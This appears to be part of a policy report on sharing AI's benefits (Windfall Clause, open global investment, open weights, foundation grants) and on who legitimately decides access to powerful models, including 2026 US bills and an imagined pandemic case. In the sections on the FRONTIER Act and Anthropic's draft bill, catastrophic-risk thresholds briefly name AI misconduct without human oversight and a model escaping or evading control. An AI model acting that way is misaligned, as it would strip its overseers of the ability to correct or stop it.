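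The amount the company owes depends on its yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The proposed rates work like income-tax brackets. For example, if world output is $120 trillion, close to its current level, a company whose profit equals 2% of that makes $2.4 trillion.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
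|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

The company would give away about $251 billion and keep more than $2.1 trillion. Divided among eight billion people, the gift comes to about $31 each. If it all went to the poorest tenth of the world, each person would get over $300, a large addition to an income below $1,100 a year.

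No AI developer is close to these profits. Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion is below the $120 billion in profit at which payments start, and it made an operating loss in its latest quarter. In the harder of Peterson's two cases, Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion in yearly revenue and would keep a quarter of it, about $368 billion, as cash. If all of that counted as profit and world output were still $120 trillion, Anthropic would owe about $2.5 billion, less than 1% of the profit. The clause would therefore raise little even if a developer were very successful, and serves as insurance against a more extreme outcome.

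The amount also depends on how many companies share the profit. Two companies that each earned $1.2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion apiece, or $21.6 billion in total, less than a tenth of what a single company would owe on the same $2.4 trillion. Charging the single company more makes some sense if the aim is to limit its power. But a company could split itself in two to save $229 billion, so the contract would have to treat businesses with the same owners as one.

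### Why a company might promise

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise is cheap if a company makes it early enough. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. If it succeeds, it owes $488 billion a year forever. After discounting those payments by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance that the company never owes anything, they estimate that the promise would cost the company about $650 million.

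The stated assumptions seem to give a figure closer to $1 billion. Either amount is small for a large company, since Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year alone.

American company directors have to act in the company's interest, but courts give them a lot of freedom to make charitable gifts that might benefit the company, such as by improving its reputation. Courts also judge these decisions by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant was reasonable because nobody could count on that outcome when it was made.

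The argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If the imagined company's chance of success were 20% instead of 1%, the same promise would cost 20 times as much. Once a company has become one of the most valuable in the world, directors who sign are giving up profits that shareholders may already expect to receive. Today's leading developers have probably missed the cheapest time to sign.

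### Who could enforce it

If the promise is only a public statement, probably nobody can make the company pay. If it is a contract with a trust or charity, the trust or charity can sue, but it also needs the right to inspect the company's accounts. Suppose the company in the table spends an extra $600 billion on research, reports $1.8 trillion in profit and cuts its payment by $120 billion. The trust then has to work out whether the research was real.

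O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might use loopholes or creative accounting, and that the clause alone can't stop a company determined to break its word. A company earning 2% of world output could outspend almost any charity on lawyers. A government could help by writing the duty into law, though it might prefer to collect a tax instead.

No AI company seems to have signed the clause. OpenAI had something similar from 2019, when it capped investors' returns at a high level and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with a 26% stake for the nonprofit (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). Dennis and colleagues knew of no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a set level.

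The stake gives the nonprofit more than the old limit on investors' returns would have if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if it does spectacularly well. Suppose the limit let investors receive $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the limit but $208 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the limit but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The change therefore gave up most of the protection against the extreme outcome that the Windfall Clause is meant for.

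### Taxing the profits instead

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. A tax would also apply to companies that would never sign a voluntary promise. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach and mentions the worry that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

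The advantage of the clause is that a company can sign it without waiting for a majority in parliament, and the money can go to people in any country. Governments spend tax revenue mostly at home. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, exceeded that in 2023. Even if American AI profits doubled US tax revenue, very little of the money might reach a clinic in Malawi.

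Governments could pay into an international fund whose money they can't easily redirect. Dennis and colleagues mention existing funds that buy vaccines and fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Countries would have to agree on who pays and whether to divide the money equally among recipient countries, divide it by population or give more to poorer countries. They would also have to decide whether to pay governments, some of which are corrupt, or send cash directly to individuals, which some governments would resent.

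### Owning part of the company

Open global investment would let people outside the company buy part of it, rather than receive a gift as they would under the Windfall Clause. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules, with shares open to people, pension funds and governments around the world. His main example is a single American company, though he is neutral on whether there should be one or several.

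Some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, while citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework can also buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. Rival states could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. It could still stop the company from releasing a dangerous product.

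Bostrom thinks the arrangement would be more likely to last than a new international body because courts, investors and governments already know how to protect shares. It would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to want the company to succeed. Owning shares wouldn't guarantee access to the AI, so a Brazilian pension fund could earn dividends from a model that Brazilian companies weren't allowed to use.

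One objection to Bostrom's plan is that poor people own very few shares. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom answers that nationalisation by the United States would distribute ownership even less equally. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would be 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's people.

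The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks nationalisation would be fairer to the world, but a farmer in Chad has no stake under either plan. Bostrom says that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people like her, and that taxes on the profits would pay for public services in many countries. Both are possible, but both depend on somebody else providing the money.

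Buying a share also differs from receiving a benefit, because the buyer pays for it. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which already reflects high hopes for its future. Suppose a country of 20 million people invests $1 billion at that price. If the company becomes ten times as valuable, the country gains $9 billion, or $450 per person. If AI disappoints investors and the shares lose 80% of their value, the country loses $800 million that it could have spent on clinics.

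A country still has a good reason to hold some shares. If AI replaces many of its workers, AI companies will probably be doing very well, so the shares would pay out when the country most needs money. Dennis and colleagues describe an international plan of this kind, called an AI Growth Bond, in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across countries.

*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects other criticisms. China limits foreign investment, and even the US may be unable to promise convincingly that it will never seize such a powerful company. Bostrom replies that these problems affect how likely the plan is to happen rather than whether it is desirable, and that foreign demand for American bonds shows a lot of trust in US promises. The writer Wei Dai objects that the plan rewards founders and early investors for work that increased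 the risk of human extinction. Bostrom thinks it is unwise to punish people financially for following the incentives of the time, but he would accept higher taxes on them as long as the rates didn't approach 100%.

### Giving away the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the same file and doesn't have to decide who deserves it. A hospital in Accra can adapt the model to local diseases and run it without sending patients' records abroad. A programmer can build a cheap app on it without paying for each answer. For these reasons, India's national AI programme uses open models to develop local applications. The hospital also has its own copy, which no foreign company or government can switch off.

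Chinese companies supplied the strongest open models of 2026. Their releases help poor countries, but they also put pressure on American prices and spread Chinese influence, so the companies may have motives other than charity. They can stop releasing new versions at any time.

A hospital that runs an openly licensed model still has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) ask what is needed beyond an open licence to provide real access. To economists, a public good is something, such as a lighthouse, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Published model weights fit this definition, but the compute needed to run them doesn't.

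The UN uses "digital public good" more specifically, to mean open software, data, standards or content that helps with the UN's development goals and meets conditions such as protecting privacy and doing no harm. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies these goods so that governments know what they can safely reuse. When Stinckwich and colleagues published their report, the alliance had certified no AI systems under its standard, although work to adapt it to AI had begun.

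AI fits the standard badly because people need a model's weights and training data, as well as its code, to rebuild or properly inspect it. But publishing medical records used in training would violate patients' privacy, and publishing the weights of a model that can design a virus could do great harm. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore treat openness as a matter of degree. Their recommendations include public compute for developing and running AI systems, training data in local languages, and a way for people to complain when a system harms them.

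Some developing countries could get most of these benefits from a narrow model that reads chest X-rays or translates farming advice, with open weights and a public body to maintain it. The case for publishing the most capable general models is much weaker, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. A developer can reduce the risk by waiting until defenders have had the model for a while and others have published similar ones, though developing countries would then get an older model to keep.

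### What developers' foundations give

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* report. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

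The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has also promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation set no deadline.

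How widely the money spreads depends on the programme. In October the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits working on community services, the arts and local journalism. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) shows that all of them are in the United States. The foundation's research on Alzheimer's and other diseases could help people anywhere, if they can afford the treatments.

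Almost all of the foundation's wealth is in the company it is supposed to oversee. If the foundation made OpenAI delay a profitable but risky model, its shares might lose value, leaving it less to give away. It could reduce this conflict by selling shares and investing elsewhere, though it would then gain less from any windfall.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, into a public benefit fund. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees intend to give too, but most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

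These sums are far larger than any government has offered for sharing AI's benefits. But they are mostly promises, and their value moves with the share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, finds that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Spending so much well is also difficult, because a charity that runs 20 good clinics can't open 2,000 in a year, even with the money. The donors also choose the causes. Some Anthropic employees care most about global health and others about animal welfare, and at least one founder is expected to give to a savings programme for American children.

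### Who gains, who pays and what the giver can take back

| Method | Who gains first | Who pays | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated cloud computing | Local developers and researchers | Governments, donors or cloud companies | Yes |
| Training and public data | Students and developers | Governments, donors or developers | Not once people have the skills or files |
| Subsidised hosted access | People with a device and a connection | The developer or a donor | Yes, within hours |
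| Open weights | Anyone who can run the model | The developer, through lost sales | No, but new versions can stop |
| Windfall Clause | People chosen by the body that distributes the money | The company's shareholders | Not while the contract holds |
| Taxes spent on aid | Countries chosen by the donor government | AI companies and their shareholders | Future payments can stop |
| Open global investment | Whoever buys shares | The buyers | Not without seizing property |
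| Foundation grants | Charities and the people they serve | Whoever gave the shares | Future grants can stop |

A developer that can withdraw access to its model can cut off an attacker, but it can also cut off a blameless hospital. Once it releases the weights openly, it can't cut off either. For a dangerous general model, it seems better to keep access revocable and share the benefits through payments that are hard to reverse, for example by giving shares to an independent fund or signing a contract that a court can enforce.

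Each method also leaves different people out. Hosted access doesn't reach people who are offline, open weights don't help those without compute, and shares exclude those without savings. Cash reaches the most people, but it can't buy a treatment that nobody has developed, or a health adviser that speaks the patient's language if none exists. A country with many poor villages might therefore use an open model about a year behind the newest in its clinics, ask a developer for subsidised access to the newest model in its main hospitals, and spend money from an international fund on electricity and nurses.

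## Who ought to decide

A clinic in Malawi can use a subsidised American model only while the developer offers it, the US government allows it and somebody pays. Any of the three can end the arrangement, and the clinic has no say. The clinic may still have better reasons to accept a refusal from one of them than from another.

### Power, legal right and legitimacy

People have the power to decide who uses an AI system if they can grant or block access to it, and the legal right if the law entitles them to decide. Their decision is legitimate if others, including those who would have decided differently, have good reason to accept it.

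A decider can have the power to control access, the right to do so, or a reason for the people affected to accept the decision, without having the other two. A thief who copies a model's weights gains the power to give them to anyone, but not the right. A parliament that bans an open model already stored on a million computers has the right to do so but little power to enforce the ban. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had enough power to take Fable 5 offline, while lawyers disputed its right to do so. Even a clear legal right would not have given an accountant in Canada a reason to accept losing the service.

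One reason to accept a decision is that the decider will probably choose better than you would. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A patient has this kind of reason to follow a pharmacist's instructions. Another reason is that you had a fair say in the decision. A voter whose side lost an election has this kind of reason to pay a tax the winners introduce.

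Decisions about access involve both questions of fact and questions of value. Whether a model can help someone build a virus is a factual question, which experts will usually answer best. How much risk strangers should bear and who gets the first 100 places are questions of value, on which an engineer has no more authority than a nurse.

### The company

The case for letting the company decide has four premises.

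1. The company built the model and owns the weights.
2. Owners may choose whom to deal with unless a law says otherwise.
3. The company knows more than anyone else about what its model can do.
4. It can reverse a mistake within hours, as long as it hosts the model itself.

Ownership supports the company's legal right to decide, and its knowledge gives other people a reason to accept its decisions. Companies have sometimes used this authority to their own disadvantage. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said it had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. The company also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic first wanted to protect its weights better and improve the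 model's alignment, and that it will wait longer if this work isn't finished.

Ownership is a weaker argument for controlling access than it seems. An electricity company owns its wires, but in many countries it can't refuse to supply a household just because it dislikes the people who live there. The law often requires owners to serve the public when people depend heavily on what they own, and people could come to depend that heavily on transformative AI.

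The company's knowledge is a better argument for letting it decide, but the company also has money at stake, and outsiders can rarely check what it tells them. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because the company had mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

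Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top, in which good practices spread because recruits and customers prefer companies that have them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest. This could well improve safety across the industry, but it doesn't help a small bank that Anthropic has refused, since the bank can't make the company reconsider. Amodei doesn't claim that such pressure is enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

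### What charters, trusts and foundations can block

AI companies have tried to make their authority more acceptable by limiting what their shareholders and executives can do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit. If a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The charter is a public statement, so someone who thinks OpenAI has broken it probably can't sue for that alone.

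Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is one part in 750,000 of the company. If Anthropic denied a hospital access, the hospital could not sue on this ground unless it first became a shareholder.

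Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design it published in 2023, the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules without the trustees' consent. The trustees can influence access by electing directors who will appoint a more careful chief executive, but the design gave them no veto over a particular release or customer.

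The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's commercial arm. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of the foundation could halt a model's release. On paper, this is the strongest internal power to block access at either company.

OpenAI's history shows why a legal right to make a decision may not be enough for it to last. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used that right to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The employees and Microsoft had the power to make the dismissal unworkable, and Altman was back within five days with most of the board gone.

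These bodies mostly exist to stop a company from doing something dangerous. They do much less for people the company denies access, because neither the trustees nor the foundation's directors answer to those people.

### The president and the agencies

A government has a duty to protect the people a model's users might harm, and it may know more than a company about foreign spies. It can also impose the same restriction on every developer in the country, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Voters can remove the government if they dislike how it uses this power.

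Donald Trump argued for executive authority in September 2026, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Elections give this authority less support than they seem to. Americans choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and they can't judge access decisions that officials keep secret. Foreigners who lose access have no vote. The government's expertise is also uneven. Its centre for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

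Informal power makes these problems worse. When the White House stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, the policy analyst Neil Chilson warned that arbitrary, informal decisions favour people with connections and can be worse than formal regulation. Thezvi agrees in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, and adds that such a system makes corruption easier and leaves companies unable to plan.

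The executive also uses AI itself, and Trump's order of June 2026 lets the government use a powerful new model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains why government use needs checks of its own. One of the main limits on presidential power is that a president depends on soldiers and civil servants, whose values often differ from the president's. AI could take over much of their work. The institute proposes requiring Congress's consent for major government uses of AI, much as the Senate approves senior officials. Without a rule like this, a president could deny a model to others while using it to escape that limit.

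Supporters of executive authority can reply that some dangers need an immediate response. If a model is helping criminals break into hospitals, officials can order the company to stop it that night, while Congress may need months. This is a good argument for a temporary power to block a model, but not for letting officials choose a company's customers indefinitely. Thezvi thinks a formal system of prior approval for only the most powerful models may be necessary, but expects an improvised one to work badly.

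### A legislature with courts

Within one country, the most legitimate arrangement seems to be for elected lawmakers to set the rules on access to transformative AI, officials with technical knowledge to apply them, and judges with no stake in the result to check that the officials have followed them. This is because it leaves facts mostly to experts and value judgments to elected representatives. Lawmakers can write and publish a rule before they know which company or country it will favour. A company that loses can read the reasons and appeal, and voters who dislike the rule can campaign to change it.

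Congress has been too slow to make much use of that claim. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft law on AI, which they later split into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

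Companies also try to shape the law. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). A vote in Congress doesn't make a rule fair if the companies it covers wrote most of it.

Congress can set the standard and leave an agency to apply it to each model, as it does with new medicines. The 2026 proposals all divide responsibility in some way like this, but they differ on who can stop a model and how soon a judge gets involved.

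| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing at Commerce, then a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | The judge rules first |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | A government authority | An unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | Clear procedures |
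| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | National governments, under their own laws | Left to each country | Independent experts examine developers |

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by the AI without human oversight, or the AI escaping control.

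*The FRONTIER Act* (bill text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary issue orders that apply to particular people, purposes or ways of accessing a model. The Secretary could therefore control access to a model as well as its release, for example by letting hospitals keep using one that is closed to everyone else.

A first, provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at Commerce, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but until a final order replaced it, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

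A final order would have large advantages over a confidential letter. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to publish it, with some redactions, and a court could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill would also forbid everyone in the federal government, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason. In his June letter, Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that the bill doesn't cover such a letter.

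### Anthropic's draft, and a lower threshold

Under the bill that Anthropic circulated in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and no other agency or official could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be imminent and foreseeable, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. It would also have to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

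Asking a judge before stopping a model protects companies and their users from a mistaken ban, but it leaves a dangerous model running while the judge considers the evidence. The FRONTIER Act avoids that delay but gives companies and users less protection from a mistaken ban. A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Mother Jones objects that Anthropic's draft would not let the government act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers, so much of the same criticism applies. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right, because once officials can prove a disaster is imminent, they may have little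 time to prevent it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Both bills would override some state laws, taking part of the decision away from states such as California and New York.

Amodei's November principles went further than his company's draft. Under them, a government authority could block training and internal use as well as release if the risk to society was unacceptable, and the danger doesn't seem to have to be imminent. He also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to be stricter.

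The 60-to-90-day wait in his plan, which the responsible agency could extend, restricts only the developer's own use of a new model. A company could sell the model to the public on the first day but would have to wait two months before using it to build a successor. The wait would reduce the head start that developers get from keeping a model to themselves.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, which exempts safety and security research. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. A law that used outside evaluators would partly address this objection, but only if the evaluators could see enough. Thezvi reports that companies have shown evaluators less than an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

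OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would leave more of the decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in the proposal can't block a release. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which would take the decision away from everyone, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

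The political outlook has changed since these proposals appeared. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

All these proposals concern who may restrict access, and none would require a company to serve a clinic it had refused. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing the clinic's needs, because it would require verifiers to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. But its definition doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a verifier could reasonably ignore patients in Malawi.

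### A wider body

An American law could be fair to Americans and still ignore everyone else. The argument for a worldwide body starts from that problem.

1. The harms and benefits of transformative AI cross borders.
2. People whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it.
3. National governments answer only to their own citizens.
4. So a wider body should make, or at least share in, the most important decisions.

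Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, defend the first premise by arguing that no country can escape AI's risks or control them alone. They want a system centred on the United Nations, and they criticise export controls. Contributors to their report include people from Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba Cloud, which have a commercial interest in ending those controls, but that doesn't weaken the point about risks.

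The second premise is harder to apply. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so the principle might give everybody a vote on nearly everything. Limiting the principle to serious effects helps, but someone then has to decide which effects are serious.

A worldwide body also has little power of its own. The UN, for example, can't switch off a data centre in Virginia. Many of the governments that vote there are dictatorships, so their votes don't give their citizens a say. A majority of states might favour giving a surveillance tool to governments that would use it against their own people.

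Defenders of a wider body can answer that it doesn't need to approve individual customers. Belfield proposes an international agency that would promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits, and check that countries follow safety rules. The agency could get its leverage from chips, because several steps in making the best ones depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The few countries where the chip companies are based would still control that leverage, so the agency would depend on their consent.

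Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances towards superintelligence but preserve access to current, safe AI. Two governments this powerful could enforce an agreement far better than the UN could. For people in Brazil or Kenya, though, the agreement would mostly replace one foreign decider with two.

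Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a broader but looser agreement. In September 2026 he said governments must take the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies, as Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported. In November he proposed a Manchester Compact, which members of the G20 group of large economies would agree at a summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

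- Humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The last of these is most relevant to access, but it doesn't define "bad actor". Each government would presumably decide for itself, so the United States and China could sign the same text and still deny access to each other's hospitals. The compact would create common standards for judging a developer's safety, and a country that met them would have a better argument for access, though not a right to it.

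The G20 includes the United States, China and the African Union, so the compact could cover the main developers and give African countries some collective voice. But Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that neither companies nor the US government can rely on public trust. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed had the same doubts.

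American decisions affect people in other countries, so their opinions matter too. In a Pew survey of 25 countries later in 2025, the median share of people who trusted the European Union to regulate AI was about half, compared with a little over a third for the United States and about a quarter for China.

These surveys predate the restrictions of 2026 and asked about regulation in general, so they don't show whom people would trust to choose a model's users. People can also trust a decider who doesn't deserve it, so trust isn't the same as legitimacy. But a company or president who claims to decide on the public's behalf should at least be able to explain why so much of the public is unconvinced.

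### A cure that the government won't export

Suppose a new virus is killing 2,000 people a week in a country that is not an American ally. A US company has an AI system that could end the pandemic by designing a treatment for each strain. The US government has banned the system's export because it could also design a weapon. The country asks the company for access.

Governments have faced milder versions of this choice. In March 2021 Italy used an EU export rule to block 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine from going to Australia, a friendly democracy. Italy pointed to shortages in Europe and to Australia's low number of cases. A country with many cases and no alliance would need the doses more but would probably have less influence over the decision.

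If the company decides, it may well say yes. It knows how the system works, and it can monitor the country's use and close the account. But it probably can't tell whether the laboratory asking for help also works for the army, and if it guesses wrong, the victims will be people who never chose that risk. It also has no legal right to defy the ban. Executives who are wrong about the danger will feel just as justified in breaking the law as those who are right, which is a problem for people who think 2,000 deaths a week justify doing so. The company has a much stronger case for challenging the ban in court and publicly asking for an exception than for defying it.

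The executive may know what the laboratory does, and it has the power to enforce its decision. It also has reasons to refuse that are unrelated to weapons. Officials could demand a military base or mining contract in return for the treatment. The country's patients have no reason to regard such a refusal as legitimate, even if American voters approve of it.

A legislature could have written an exception for medical emergencies years earlier, when nobody knew which country would need it. A judge could then ask whether the government's evidence about the laboratory was good enough. But if the ban were a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, it could last 45 days before a court reviewed it, and about 13,000 people in the country would die in that time. The bill gives the developer the hearing at the Commerce Department, so the country would also depend on the developer to argue its case.

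An international health body could listen to the country and its neighbours and send inspectors to the laboratory, but it couldn't make the company turn the system on. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 that aims to share vaccines and treatments more fairly, but they left the details of the sharing system to a later annex. The United States had already withdrawn from the talks.

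The dispute is easier to settle if the country asks for the treatment instead of the system. Its doctors could send the virus's genetic sequence to the company, whose staff would run the system in the United States and send back a design for a drug, or finished pills if the design itself was dangerous.

The government has a good reason to keep the system at home, and its own people have some reason to accept this, since an engineered virus could kill them too. An export ban that also covered the pills would need another justification, such as a shortage at home, and officials would have to defend it openly.

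The best arrangement for this case would give each decision-maker a limited role. The company would explain what the system can do and how to share the treatment safely. Officials would present their evidence about the laboratory, and international inspectors would check it where the country let them in. A judge would apply the medical exception within days, after hearing from both the country and the company. The patients would still have no vote on the American law governing their treatment, which is a good reason to let other countries help write the exception before the next pandemic.
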